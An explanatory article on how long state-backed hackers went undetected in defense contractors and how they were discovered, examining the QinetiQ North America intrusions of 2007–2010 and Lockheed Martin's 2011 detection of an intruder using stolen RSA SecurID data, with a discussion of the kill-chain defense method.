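# How long state intruders stayed hidden in defense firms, and who found them

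## What dwell time and discovery route mean

A state intruder is a hacking group that works for a government, or that investigators judge to do so. Official reports often use the phrase "advanced persistent threat" (APT). State intruders have repeatedly spent months or years inside the networks of firms that supply the armed forces of the United States, Australia and South Korea, and the firms have often learned of it from somebody else. The two most important facts about each case are the dwell time, which is how long the intruder was inside before the firm knew, and the discovery route, which is how the firm found out. A dwell time depends on which dates the writer picked and which records survived, and a reported discovery route may leave out people who knew earlier.

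### Defense contractors and what intruders want from them

A defense contractor is a company that supplies a military. The prime contractor signs the contract with the military and usually gives parts of the work to subcontractors, who may pass some of it to smaller firms. In *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, Terry Kalka quotes the US Defense Department's official definition from a 2024 strategy. The definition covers domestic and foreign companies "at all levels", including those that make single parts or provide software. Kalka directs a Pentagon unit that exchanges threat information with more than 1,300 of these firms and organizations. He lists makers of whole weapon systems, small suppliers with no competitor, and research centers attached to universities among those who may join.

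The whole population is much larger. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2014 *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* counts more than 10,000 "cleared" contractors alone, meaning firms permitted to handle classified information. Prime contractors pass sensitive data to subcontractors along with the work, and may lose track of it. One prime contractor told the committee that only a break-in at a particular subcontractor's network would concern the military. When the committee asked it to check, it found contract documents on several subcontractors' networks and on its own.

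State intruders want weapons designs from defense firms because the designs save a rival years of research and help it work out how to defeat the weapons. The Senate committee lists two further aims, which are intelligence on what a military can do and intends to do, and a lasting presence in a network that the intruder could use to disrupt operations in a war. By the committee's account, the Chinese military took emails, documents, user accounts, passwords and source code from one transport contractor between 2008 and 2010, which would serve all of these purposes. Intruders' targets change as technology does. Google's *How we're helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats* lists drones among the main interests of state hackers who target American and European suppliers, and ranks China first by number of campaigns.

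A firm that watches the data leaving its network could notice an intruder copying out a large archive of drawings. An intruder whose only aim is the third, a lasting presence, is harder to detect this way because they create very little traffic.

### Four dates, and an example

Every intrusion has four dates worth distinguishing. First access is the day the intruder gets into the network. First notice is the day anyone in the firm first sees evidence of the intrusion or hears of it from outside. Confirmation is the day the firm or its hired specialists establish that someone got in. Eviction is the day the intruder is removed from the network.

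Dwell time runs from first access to first notice, though published figures do not always use that end point. Reed (2023), writing for IBM, explains the best-known statistic, from the security company Mandiant, as the median number of days an attacker is present "before being detected". Detection here could mean an alert that nobody followed up, or only the finding that confirmed the intrusion.

In this invented example, a firm makes antenna parts for a missile manufacturer. On 3 March an intruder logs in with an employee's stolen password. On 10 November an FBI agent phones to say that a computer at the firm has been in contact with a suspicious server. The firm's only IT manager scans that computer, finds nothing and goes back to his other work. In January the missile manufacturer asks about some odd emails, and the firm hires specialists, who find the intruder's software on eleven machines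 on 20 February. The specialists spend the spring identifying every way the intruder could get back in, and on 15 May they close all of them at once.

| Where the clock stops | Date | Days since first access |
|---|---|---|
| First notice (the phone call) | 10 November | 252 |
| Confirmation | 20 February | 354 |
| Eviction | 15 May | 438 |

The intruder was inside for eight months, nearly a year, or more than fourteen months, depending on what is measured. The first figure is how long the firm was unaware of the intrusion. The other two add the time it took to believe the warning and to act on it, which is a separate failing. Dwell time covers only the first period, so it is a poor measure of how well a firm responded. A firm that ignored the FBI for three months has the same dwell time as one that started work the afternoon it was warned.

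A long gap before eviction may be deliberate. If responders remove one piece of the intruder's software at a time, they warn him that they have noticed, and he can switch to another they have not found. They may also wait at the FBI's request. The Justice Department inspector general's 2019 *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process* describes how FBI agents often ask a victim for permission to monitor its systems so that they can watch the intruder.

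### How investigators date the first access

Investigators reconstruct the time of a break-in from logs, the stored records of activity on computers and networks. Logs show who logged in and from where, which machines connected to which outside addresses, and what a web server received. Investigators start from a clue, such as the address of a suspicious server, and search the logs for every machine that contacted it. On those machines they look for unfamiliar programs and the accounts that ran them. They then search for those programs and accounts, working backwards until they find no earlier traces.

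Investigators can trace an intrusion back only to the earliest surviving evidence, which may not show when it began. In the invented case, suppose the firm keeps its logs for ninety days and the specialists copy them on 20 February. The oldest entry dates from 22 November, and the intruder is already active in it. Unless an older file shows earlier activity, the specialists will write that he had access "since at least" 22 November. A reader who ignores "at least" will calculate a dwell time of ninety days to confirmation instead of 354, and will wrongly place the first access after the FBI's phone call.

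Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the company's yearly summary of the breaches it investigates, gives 90 days as the standard for how long firms keep logs. It also reports that intrusions with a hidden-access program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. A firm that kept logs for 90 days and discovered such an intruder on day 393 would have no logs from the first ten months. Mandiant's investigators presumably had older evidence in at least some cases, or they could not have arrived at 393 days. Where they had none, their count would have been too short.

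The start of an intrusion may be missing from the logs simply because they were not kept long enough. Mandiant also describes intruders who clear system logs and change the recorded times of files, so that a recently planted program appears to be years old and part of the original installation. Other intruders choose devices that keep few records. In *M-Trends 2026*, the post that introduced the report, Kutscher (2026) points to routers and remote-access devices, which have little storage and cannot run the usual security software. If the intruder's program exists only in the memory of such a device, investigators may find few traces. Mandiant advises sending logs at once to a separate central store, where an intruder on the original machine cannot reach them, and keeping them far longer than ninety days.

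A late warning makes all of this worse. One company told the Justice Department's auditors that the FBI had notified it of an event nine months after it happened. The agent's information was thorough, but the company had trouble getting logs that old and had to bring in an outside firm.

Investigators can also overstate dwell time by mistaking a failed login attempt, or traces of an unrelated criminal's visit, for the start of the intrusion. But lost logs, which make an intrusion look shorter than it was, are a much more common problem, so a stated dwell time is best read as a minimum unless the investigators explain how they know they found the way in.

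### Discovery routes

A firm can learn that it has an intruder in roughly six ways.

A firm may detect an intruder itself, through an alert, an employee who reports a strange email, or a technician who notices unusual server activity at night. A government agency in its own country may tell it, which in the United States is called victim notification. A foreign or allied intelligence service may have seen the intrusion first. Investigators working on a separate breach may come across the firm's name or files. A customer or supplier may notice something, since their networks connect to the firm's and they exchange email with it every day. Or the attacker may announce himself.

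Mandiant sorts its cases into only three groups, according to whether the organization found the evidence itself, an outsider told it, or the attacker did. Attackers mostly announce themselves to demand a ransom, which Mandiant links to the business model of gangs that lock up a victim's files and need the victim to know. Spies want to stay hidden, so this route hardly matters for state intruders. Mandiant's "external" group combines police, allied intelligence services and customers, although they see different things. A customer sees a malicious email arrive from the firm, while an intelligence service may see the intruder's side of the operation and know nothing about the firm's network.

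Discovery routes also overlap. Suppose an allied service passes a list of addresses to an American agency, the agency passes it to the FBI, and the FBI notifies the firm. The firm will remember that the FBI found the intrusion, and any public account will probably repeat that. The discovery route in a case file is usually just the last link in such a chain. Credit for a firm's own monitoring has the same problem, because its security team may have started looking after hearing a rumor from a supplier.

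The seventh outcome is that nobody discovers the intrusion. When some contractors reported no intrusions, the Senate committee noted that they were not aware of any, which does not rule out undetected ones.

### How an agency can know before the victim does

Three American agencies recur in the cases. The FBI leads investigations of significant intrusions and usually notifies the victim. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) says it deals with criminal, terrorist and foreign intelligence threats to the Navy and Marine Corps "ashore, afloat, and in cyberspace". Its work extends to their suppliers; in March 2025 it publicized the indictment of Chinese nationals over a long campaign to steal data from cleared contractors. The Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3), which the Air Force runs for the whole Defense Department, examines digital evidence. Its contractor unit, which Kalka directs,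 receives the incident reports that defense firms must file. According to DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*, the unit also offers member firms free forensic work. In 2014 NCIS and DC3 both belonged to an FBI-led task force that shared information about intrusions among its member agencies.

Outsiders can learn of an intrusion before the victim does because an intruder rarely connects to his target directly. He works through servers that he has rented or broken into elsewhere, and he tends to use the same ones against many victims. An agency that can watch such a server, through a court order, the hosting company's cooperation or an intelligence operation, sees the address of every network that connects to it. These can include the network of a firm that has noticed nothing. The agency then knows that there has been contact and when, but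 it may not know what the intruder did inside the firm's network.

An investigation at one firm can lead agents to other victims in much the same way. If the firm lets them monitor its network, they can see where the stolen files go and whose files are already there. They may also find that the intruder used the firm's network to reach a business partner. A 2016 presidential directive makes finding further victims part of the FBI's job, and the Justice Department's auditors identified 44 victim notifications in a single national security case.

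More recently, the government has been able to see data from the firms' own networks. Kalka's unit analyzes logs from more than 350 contractors' firewalls, which filter traffic at the edge of a network, and compares them with threat information. He claims that 95 percent of this information cannot be bought commercially. A connection that looks ordinary to a firm's own staff may match an address on a government list.

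An agency that learns of an intrusion still has to tell the firm. According to the auditors' 2019 description, an FBI headquarters unit rated the severity of an incident and a supervisor decided whether to notify the victim. The request then went to the field office for the victim's area, whose agents preferred to visit in person. Federal guidelines allowed investigators to hold back a notification that would interfere with a case, though the FBI's cyber agents had to consider giving it even then. Information from other agencies was almost always classified, so agents had to get some of it downgraded before they could share it. Some notices were also delayed to protect the identities of American firms named in another agency's intelligence. Useful notices contained an affected network address, a date and enough description for the firm to search its logs. Of the 14 victims the auditors consulted,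 seven had received at least one notice that came too late or had too little detail to act on.

Dwell time lasts until somebody at the firm learns of the intrusion, so a dwell time of a year may include months in which an agency already knew. Even the government finds it hard to say how many months. The FBI's database had entries for when an agency first observed a threat, when it identified the victim and when the victim was notified. Auditors wanted to use these entries to calculate the average delay, but the records were too unreliable. In at least 61 cases, the notification was dated before the agency first observed the incident.

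## QinetiQ North America, 2007–2010: warned by Navy investigators

QinetiQ North America, the American branch of a British defense company, supplied the US government with drones, bomb-disposal robots, satellites and military software. In December 2007 an agent of NCIS, the Navy's investigative service, told the firm that hackers were taking data from two employees' laptops. Intruders were still getting into its network in 2010. By then NASA and the FBI had also contacted the firm, and it had hired at least three security companies. The intruders could stay because managers treated each warning as a separate incident and gave each team of investigators a narrow job.

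Nearly everything public about the case comes from a Bloomberg investigation published at the start of May 2013. Its reporters used emails and reports that activists had stolen from HBGary, one of the security companies, and interviewed people who had worked on the case. Other outlets retold the story within days, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. Where they disagree, at least one has probably misread Bloomberg.

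### The warnings of December 2007 and January 2008

The NCIS agent found the theft while working on a separate investigation. The agent told the firm about two laptops but, according to The Register's *'Chinese' attack sucks secrets from US defence contractor* (2013), left out key details, including that the hackers were also attacking other contractors. The firm brought in an investigator, Brian Dykstra, and gave him four days, International Business Times reported. Dykstra said the firm thought it had an ordinary virus and that he urged it to look further.

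SiliconANGLE's *US Military Contractor Hacked* (2013) gives a different account, in which two employees noticed that someone had deleted confidential data. That would mean the firm's own staff discovered the intrusion. In the other accounts of the discovery, the Navy agent made the call, and a reporter could easily have misread "losing data" as deletion.

NASA gave the next warning, which International Business Times dates to 7 January 2008. Hackers were trying to break into NASA's systems from one of QinetiQ's computers. The Register and Dark Reading also name NASA among the organizations that raised the alarm. All three rely on Bloomberg and none quotes NASA, so the claim has no independent confirmation. It is plausible, though, because NASA could have traced an attack on its own network to QinetiQ's address without secret intelligence.

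A virus might explain two leaking laptops, but it is a poor explanation for someone using a QinetiQ computer to attack a government agency a few weeks later. Together, the two warnings gave the firm good reason to search every machine it owned, but International Business Times reported that it would not spend much on further investigation. *Company Hit By Chinese Hackers Still a Trusted Fed Supplier*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes attacks on other computers over the following months, which the firm again handled as isolated incidents.

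In 2008, investigators also found that anyone in the car park of a QinetiQ building in Waltham, Massachusetts, could reach the corporate network over unsecured Wi-Fi. They discovered that a secretary's computer had been sending the firm's data to a server in Russia, undetected, for about two and a half years. That theft seems to have been unrelated to the Chinese one. It is the only intrusion in the case for which published accounts clearly state a long dwell time, though most accounts give it one sentence or omit it.

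### A slow theft in 2009

The largest measured theft was from the Technology Solutions Group, the division that worked on drones and robots. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese hackers drained secrets from top US military and spy contractor*, which quotes Bloomberg, the intruders spent 251 days in 2009 raiding at least 151 laptops and servers. They cataloged the division's source code and engineering data and copied out 20 gigabytes before they were stopped.

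The intruders sent the data out in small packets to avoid notice. Spread evenly over 251 days, 20 gigabytes comes to about 80 megabytes a day, roughly what one employee might send in email attachments. An alarm set to catch one large transfer would have missed these packets.

Whoever stopped the raid probably did not remove the intruders completely. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in 2010 the firm found malware that had been running on its network since 2009.

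The intruders also obtained more than 13,000 passwords over the first two and a half years, according to Softpedia's *QinetiQ is one of the 30 companies targeted by the Comment Crew* (2013). An intruder with a working password can log in as an employee without using malicious software, which leaves little for a virus scanner to find. The usual defense is two-factor authentication, which requires a one-time code from a separate device as well as the password. QinetiQ did not use it for remote logins. Mandiant, another of the security companies the firm had hired, noticed this and recommended a fix that The Register describes as simple, but QinetiQ did not act on the advice.

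Months later, in March 2010, the intruders logged in through the remote-access system, as employees working from home did. Over four days they went through at least 14 servers, focusing on the Pittsburgh office, which specialized in advanced robotics. They also used a stolen password to get into the computer of the firm's technology control officer in Huntsville, Alabama. The computer held an inventory of the firm's most sensitive weapons technology and source code. *QinetiQ breached by long Chinese cyber espionage campaign* (Paganini, 2013) quotes Bloomberg's description of the inventory as a map to all of the company's digital secrets.

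### The clean-up of 2010 and the FBI's call

In 2010 the firm hired HBGary and Terremark, a security business that belonged to Verizon. HBGary found malicious software almost at once. Its July 2010 report, quoted in eWeek, covered two of the attacks and counted at least 71 compromised systems, about 3.5 percent of those examined, which implies a search of roughly 2,000 machines. Softpedia's claim that the software was on "most" of the firm's computers is very likely wrong.

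Christopher Day, then a senior vice president at Terremark, told Bloomberg that his team had found traces of the intruders almost everywhere it looked. That can be consistent with a rate of 3.5 percent, because Day was talking about divisions and product lines, and an intruder who holds one or two machines in each division, plus the passwords, can reach the rest. According to Nextgov's *PLA wiretaps Bond-like defense contractor in U.S* (2013), the affected machines included those of the chief operating officer, a division vice president and dozens of engineers and software architects.

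The true number may also have been higher than 71. HBGary had installed monitoring software on employees' computers, but it did not work properly and used so much processing power that many employees deleted it, eventually with managers' permission, according to SiliconANGLE. HBGary could no longer monitor those machines. The Register adds that the investigators argued with each other, which probably hindered their work.

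The two companies cleaned the systems, and according to Softpedia the clean-up held for a couple of months. Then the FBI told QinetiQ that it was losing data again. The retellings give no firm date for the call. International Business Times mentions it alongside events of June 2010, but HBGary was still reporting in July. If the clean-up followed that report, the call came in the autumn. None of the retellings explains how the intruders got back in, or whether they had ever left. Stolen passwords that still worked, or the intruders' software on a machine that nobody had checked, would have been enough to give them access.

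In December 2010 Phil Wallisch, HBGary's lead investigator, wrote to a colleague that when an attacker has been inside for years, "your data is gone". He added that he no longer felt any urgency.

### Three years between warning and eviction

| Date | Who gave the warning | What the firm did | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | NCIS | Gave one investigator four days | A search beyond the two employees |
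| January 2008 | NASA | Handled it as a new, separate incident | Connecting it with the NCIS warning |
| 2008 | Investigators, on the Wi-Fi and the Russian theft | Handled these as isolated too | A review of the whole network |
| Some months before March 2010 | Mandiant, on remote logins | Nothing, by the published accounts | Two-factor authentication |
| 2010 | HBGary and Terremark | Paid for a clean-up | Keeping the monitoring software running |
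| Later in 2010 | FBI | Not reported | Not reported |

Nobody has published the date on which the Chinese intruders first got into QinetiQ, so their dwell time could have been a week or several years. Press accounts say that the hackers were inside for three years, but the first notice came in December 2007, at the start of that period. Nextgov has the hacks beginning "as early as 2007", but that may only be the year in which somebody noticed them.

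From the warning in December 2007 until at least the autumn of 2010, the firm had evidence of intruders but did not manage to keep them out. SiliconANGLE reports that somebody cut off their access after three years, but doesn't say who or when. International Business Times and Paganini say the spying lasted until 2012, but they describe no break-in after 2010. The 2012 events they mention are a contract award and the federal inquiries.

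The published evidence suggests that after 2008 the firm faced a continuing intrusion, not separate break-ins that it dealt with one by one. Software planted in 2009 was still running in 2010, and passwords stolen in one raid opened the way to others. The evidence doesn't rule out separate break-ins in 2008. But a firm that the same group breaks into repeatedly needs much the same full search as one with a single long intrusion.

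The government shares some of the blame. The NCIS agent knew, or could have learned, that QinetiQ was one of many victims, and the firm would have found that more useful than the names of two employees. eWeek reports that federal investigators visited the firm many times between December 2007 and late 2010. The government presumably learned a good deal about the campaign in that time, but the accounts do not show how much of it reached the firm. Still, by the end of 2008 QinetiQ had heard enough from outside to justify a full search, whether or not anyone had told it about the other victims.

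### What the intruders took

The best figure for the theft is 20 gigabytes, from the firm's internal damage assessment, which Bloomberg obtained. Reporters converted this into 1.3 million pages of documents or more than 3.3 million pages of spreadsheets, which some retellings wrongly list as separate thefts. The Register and Dark Reading write of "terabytes", at least a hundred times as much, without explaining where the number comes from. The assessment covers the 2009 raid, so the total for all the years must be higher, but nobody has published that total.

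Several outlets call the stolen material classified. CRN's *Chinese Attackers Infiltrate Defense Contractor, Steal Sensitive Military Technology*, which describes the damage assessment, uses the more cautious phrase "sensitive military technology". The intruders reached the computers of some engineers who held security clearances, but those computers did not necessarily hold classified files.

Maintenance data for the Army's combat helicopters and the software that controls the firm's military robots attracted most attention. A university specialist consulted by Bloomberg said the helicopter data could show where each aircraft was deployed, how many hours it had flown and how well it performed. The robot software drew attention because the intruders had reached the computer of a specialist in it. In April 2012 the Chinese army unveiled a bomb-disposal robot that looked like QinetiQ's Dragon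 Runner. The resemblance is not the proof that POGO takes it for, because engineers can copy a robot's shape from photographs and nobody has shown that the Chinese machine runs QinetiQ's code. Jim Butterworth, HBGary's security chief, told CRN that stolen plans do not include the testing and expertise behind a weapon, and that the thieves would still have to steal the expertise.

### Who the investigators blamed

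The investigators blamed the Comment Crew, a group named for hiding messages to its malicious software in the comments of web pages. In the July 2010 report that eWeek quotes, HBGary based its view on a remote-control program that the intruders had built from source code instead of using a ready-made kit. HBGary believed the program was "tightly coupled" to a Chinese group that targeted the Defense Department and its contractors. This judgment rests on the tools, which other groups can obtain. The Register noted that Bloomberg's article did not explain how the investigators had settled on the Comment Crew.

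The link to the Chinese military came later, from other evidence. In February 2013 Mandiant published a report that identified the group as Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army and tied it to attacks on 141 organizations. The Christian Science Monitor's *State role in cyberespionage campaign?* quotes a skeptic who saw "a lot of weird coincidence" but no hard evidence that the hackers worked in the unit's Shanghai building. Mandiant argued that the alternative was unlikely, since it would require a secret, well-funded organization of Chinese speakers to have run the same kind of operation for years just outside the unit's gates. The Christian Science Monitor's *US security firm accuses Chinese military unit of cyber espionage* reports that Chinese officials replied that the military had never supported hacking of any kind.

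Mandiant's report supports the link between the Comment Crew and the Chinese army. The link between the QinetiQ intrusion and the Comment Crew depends on HBGary's interpretation of the software and whatever else the investigators told Bloomberg. That second link is probably right, given that the same campaign hit about 30 defense contractors, but the public can check less of the evidence for it.

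### What the leaked emails can and cannot establish

The public learned of all this only because members of Anonymous, a loose group of activist hackers, broke into HBGary, which had investigated the intrusions, and posted its email online in 2011. The emails included hundreds of messages and dozens of reports about QinetiQ, and Bloomberg's reporters went through them two years later.

The emails are almost certainly genuine. HBGary at first accused Anonymous of falsifying information. Anonymous replied, in IT Pro's *Anonymous empire strikes back against HBGary*, that it had posted the inboxes unedited and that most messages carried digital signatures, which stop matching if anyone alters the text. By 2013, HBGary executives and Day had confirmed to Bloomberg that the material was authentic.

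The leaked HBGary documents include details that firms rarely disclose and official reports usually omit, such as a client letting its staff delete the security software and an investigator giving up. Bob Slapnik, a vice president at HBGary, joked crudely about QinetiQ's incompetence after the company won Pentagon money in 2010 to advise on countering cyberespionage. Mandiant's 2013 report, by contrast, covered 141 victims and named none of them.

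An authentic email can still be wrong or unfair. HBGary sold security software and investigations, and its staff had reasons to blame the client for a failed clean-up, particularly when the client's employees were deleting HBGary's product. HBGary arrived only in 2010, so the account of 2007 and 2008 relies on older documents and on what people like Dykstra remembered more than five years later. The emails cannot establish when the intruders first gained access or what the FBI and NCIS knew, and they record managers' decisions more fully than their reasons.

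Neither QinetiQ nor the government has published an account of the break-ins. The firm's spokesman told Bloomberg that it does not discuss its security measures, and it did not answer questions from Infosecurity Magazine or POGO. The FBI, the Pentagon and NCIS all opened inquiries but published no results. The State Department could have withdrawn the firm's permission to handle military technology but did not. In May 2012 the Transportation Department gave QinetiQ a $4.7 million contract for cybersecurity work. Contractors had no general legal duty to report break-ins at the time. In December 2012, a rule requiring firms with security clearances to report them was still only a proposed amendment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Defense Contractors Don't Want to Say When They've Been Hacked* (2012).

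The emails about QinetiQ became public because Anonymous happened to hack a company it had hired. Nobody has published a comparable set about the other contractors in the campaign, which number about 29. Some may have searched fully after their first warning. Others may have done worse than QinetiQ or never been warned.

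## Lockheed Martin, 2011: caught by its own staff after a supplier was breached

Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor, found an intruder itself in May 2011, whereas QinetiQ had learned of its intruders from the Navy, NASA and the FBI. Lockheed's intruder had logged in with a business partner's valid credentials, and the firm's security staff noticed the user's odd behavior. By Lockheed's account, they shut him out before he took anything. Lockheed had some warning, because RSA, which made its login tokens, had announced a breach two months earlier.

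### What RSA lost and what it told its customers

RSA, a division of the data-storage company EMC, sold SecurID, the kind of two-factor login system that QinetiQ lacked for remote logins. The employee's token is a small device that computes each one-time code from a secret random number called the seed. The employer's login server uses its own copy of the seed to check the code. A thief who has the seed and the formula can produce the same codes without the token, but still has to find out whose token it is and the password or PIN that goes with it.

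The intruders got into RSA by email. According to an account by Uri Rivner of EMC, summarized in Wanner's *RSA/EMC* (2011), they wrote to employees who were not especially senior, and one of them opened an attached spreadsheet. ITPro's *The file that helped hack RSA found* reports that the security company F-Secure later found the original message. It was dated 3 March 2011, went to one employee with two others copied in, and was made to look as if it came from a careers network. Opening the attachment installed a program that gave hidden access.

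RSA's own monitoring caught the attack while it was going on, and the company announced it on 17 March. If that email was the way in, the intruders had at most two weeks, but they still stole SecurID data, which mattered most.

RSA told customers in its announcement that the thieves had taken information related to SecurID. It was confident that this would not allow a "successful direct attack" on any customer, but it conceded that the information might weaken the system "as part of a broader attack". It did not mention seeds. In an accompanying notice, *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*, RSA urged customers to enforce strong passwords and PINs, distrust emails and phone calls asking for credentials, and watch for changes in users' access rights. SiliconANGLE (2011) reported that RSA gave individual customers more detail, but under nondisclosure agreements. Columbia University's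 *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), a blog post written after news of the Lockheed attack came out, used the case to show the danger of a security supplier not being open about its breaches.

Lockheed acted on the warning. IEEE Spectrum's *Lockheed Martin Cyber Attack* quotes a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency soon decided the tokens alone were not enough for access to "critical infrastructure", and that contractors including Lockheed began asking employees for an extra password. But Lockheed kept using the existing tokens, and the extra password did not stop the intruder.

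Replacing the tokens may not have been enough either. Northrop Grumman, another large contractor, reportedly switched to a different vendor's tokens immediately after RSA's announcement, according to eWeek's *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID Tokens*. It still shut down its network in late May, without warning even its senior managers. Northrop would not comment, so the reason is uncertain.

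### A partner's login, used for the wrong files

Most of what is known about the detection comes from a February 2013 conference talk by Steve Adegbite, Lockheed's director of cybersecurity. "We almost missed it," he said, according to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). The intruder had the partner's credentials, including the SecurID code, and the analysts at first thought he was someone new in the department.

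He gave himself away after logging in by going after data that had nothing to do with the partner's work and trying to pull it out in stages. Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, on the same talk, adds that he repeatedly tried to open things he was not allowed to open. Many of those attempts probably failed because of a Lockheed system that refused data even to properly logged-in users who had no valid reason to see it. Each refusal left a record under the name of a user who should have had no trouble finding his own files.

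RSA's advice to customers to look for changes in access rights would not obviously have caught this intruder. He was using a real partner's account and did not need to change its rights. He stood out because he kept trying to reach things the account had no access to.

The analysts watched where the intruder went and what methods he used before they shut the attack down. Dark Reading, drawing partly on the blogger who broke the story, reported in 2011 that Lockheed disabled all remote access on the day it detected the attack and told telecommuters to work from company offices for at least a week. Four days later, the company promised remote workers new tokens and told every employee to reset their password. In a statement that eWeek summarized, chief information officer Sondra Barbour confirmed the shutdown, the resets and the new tokens, and said the company had also added a step to its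 remote login.

The intruder needed more than RSA's data. Chandra McMahon, Lockheed's chief information security officer, told reporters in 2012 that the same adversary had also stolen information from a second supplier, which she did not name, and had "put those two pieces of information together" (iTnews, *Lockheed Martin suppliers targeted by cyber attackers*). The second theft probably revealed which person used a particular token, along with the password. Neither McMahon nor Adegbite said whether that supplier knew it had an intruder. If it did know and had told Lockheed, its warning would have been far more useful than RSA's, because it would have identified the accounts to watch.

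### How long he was inside

Lockheed has never published a date of first access. In its press release of 28 May, Lockheed Martin (2011) said only that its team had detected the attack of 21 May "almost immediately". But Adegbite placed the intrusion in "May or early June" and said the analysts noticed the user, found an innocent explanation for him, and only later became suspicious.

The two accounts probably describe the same intrusion, with some details confused. Aviation Week's *Lockheed Sheds Light On Recent Cyberattack* reported that Lockheed had already concluded that the RSA breach was "a direct contributing factor" in the attack of 21 May, and McMahon's description of that attack, with its two compromised suppliers, matches Adegbite's. The accounts might still concern different attacks, since Dark Reading mentions another attempt on Lockheed at about the same time. According to Adegbite,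 the firm had never confirmed that this attempt was connected with RSA.

The dates still set a rough upper limit on how long the intruder stayed hidden. He could not have used RSA's data before it was stolen, and the email that opened RSA's network went out on 3 March, at most 79 days before 21 May. The true figure is probably far smaller, perhaps hours or days, but the only evidence for "almost immediately" is Lockheed's own statement. If Lockheed both noticed the intruder and cut off remote access on 21 May, its analysts watched him for less than a day. If they watched for longer, they first noticed him before the date in the press release.

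### Seven stages and the traces they leave

Adegbite credited the catch to a method that Lockheed's incident response team, formally created in 2004 according to Lockheed Martin (2014), had developed over several years. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, published it in 2011. They borrowed the military term "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it, and applied it to intruders. An intrusion has seven stages:

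1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses his targets, for instance by collecting names and email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: he hides an attack in an ordinary-looking file, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: he gets the file to the target, most often by email, through a website or on a USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the file runs his code, usually through a flaw in the software that opens it.
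5. Installation: the code installs a hidden-access program.
6. Command and control: the program contacts a server that he controls, and he begins to give it instructions by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: he does what he came for, which is usually to copy out data.

The intruder has to get through all seven stages, so blocking any one of them stops that attempt. Each stage also leaves traces, which the paper calls indicators, such as a network address, the digital fingerprint of a file, or a pattern of behavior. An intruder who keeps attacking the same firm tends to reuse some of his tools and servers because replacing them all is expensive, so defenders can search for the traces of one attempt in the next.

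This only works if they collect the traces from every stage, including the ones the intruder never reached. When analysts catch an intruder late, for example at stage six, they work backwards to find out how he got in. When they block an email at stage three, they still take the attachment apart to learn which program it would have installed and which server that program would have called. A firm that just deletes the email stops it but learns nothing more about the sender.

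### Three emails in March 2009

Hutchins and his co-authors illustrate the method with three attempts by one group to break into Lockheed. On 3 March 2009 the team noticed a suspicious attachment to an email about a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The person named as the sender did work for the institute, but the message came from a Yahoo address. It went to only five people, all of whom had received similar malicious emails before. The attached PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe's software that the company had acknowledged two weeks earlier but not yet fixed.

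The analysts took it apart and found a harmless PDF, which the victim would have seen on screen, and an encrypted installer for a backdoor. The PDF was an exact copy of one on the institute's website, which showed where the group had done its research. The backdoor would have connected to a particular server.

A second email arrived the next day, this time about a missile defense conference. The subject, recipients and attachment name were all new, but so much else matched that the team blocked it. The team also learned from it that the sender had logged in to Yahoo from a different network address than on 3 March.

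On 23 March somebody emailed a PowerPoint file with the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". The sender and the recipients were new. The file used a flaw that, as far as is known, neither Microsoft nor any defender knew about, so there was no patch.

| Stage | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | PDF from the institute's website | Another PDF from the same website | Unrelated slides |
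| Weaponization | Simple encryption, first key | Same encryption, same key | Same encryption, new key |
| Delivery | Sender 1, network address A | Sender 1, network address B | Sender 2, network address B |
| Exploitation | Known Adobe flaw | Same flaw | Unknown PowerPoint flaw |
| Installation | Hidden-access program | Identical program | Identical program |
| Command and control | Server X | Server X | Server X |

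No attempt reached the seventh stage. The third looked almost nothing like the first, but it came from address B, which the team knew only from studying an email it had already blocked. Hutchins and colleagues do not name the clue that alerted the team on 23 March. It was most likely address B, the only match the analysts could see before opening the file. Inside the file, they found the same program and the same server as before. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days after the email and issued a fix on 12 May, 50 days after the email.

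The example is convincing but limited. The group had a new and valuable exploit but wasted it by reusing its old program, server and address. However, the firm chose the example, and the paper gives no count of the attempts that the method missed. Defenders using the method also cannot recognize a group that changes everything between attempts, or one that the firm has never encountered. Even the first email in the example went to people the defenders already knew were targets.

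### How well the method fits the 2011 intrusion

"Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense" calls for detecting intruders in the early stages of an attack, before they have any foothold. In 2011 Lockheed caught its intruder near the end of the attack. Delivery, exploitation and installation had happened at RSA, and presumably at the second supplier, where Lockheed's analysts could not see them. At Lockheed the intruder only had to log in, and he was already trying to collect data when the analysts recognized him.

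Hutchins and his colleagues argued in their paper for preventing break-ins, but Adegbite told his audience that the investment needed to keep people out "is too high" and that the aim should be to stop them leaving with anything useful. The seven stages may have helped his team decide where to put its barriers. Old traces may also have helped the analysts understand whom they were watching, since McMahon said that Lockheed had tracked this adversary for years. But by Adegbite's account, the first signs were refused requests and a user whose interests didn't fit their role, and a firm could look for both without adopting the rest of the method.

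### How much of the success outsiders can check

It is fairly safe to believe that Lockheed's own staff found the intruder. No agency or supplier has claimed credit, and Lockheed admitted that it nearly missed him, which a firm trying to look good would be unlikely to volunteer. RSA's announcement helped, but it did not identify an intruder or an account.

The claim that the intruder took nothing is weaker. In the press release, a week after detection and with the investigation still open, Lockheed said that no "customer, program or employee personal data" had been compromised. By 2013 Adegbite was making the broader claim that "No information was lost". Threatpost reported that the attackers removed data in stages, but also that Lockheed stopped them before they removed anything sensitive. They may only have gathered files in one place inside the network, as intruders often do before sending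 them out, or they may have taken some unimportant files.

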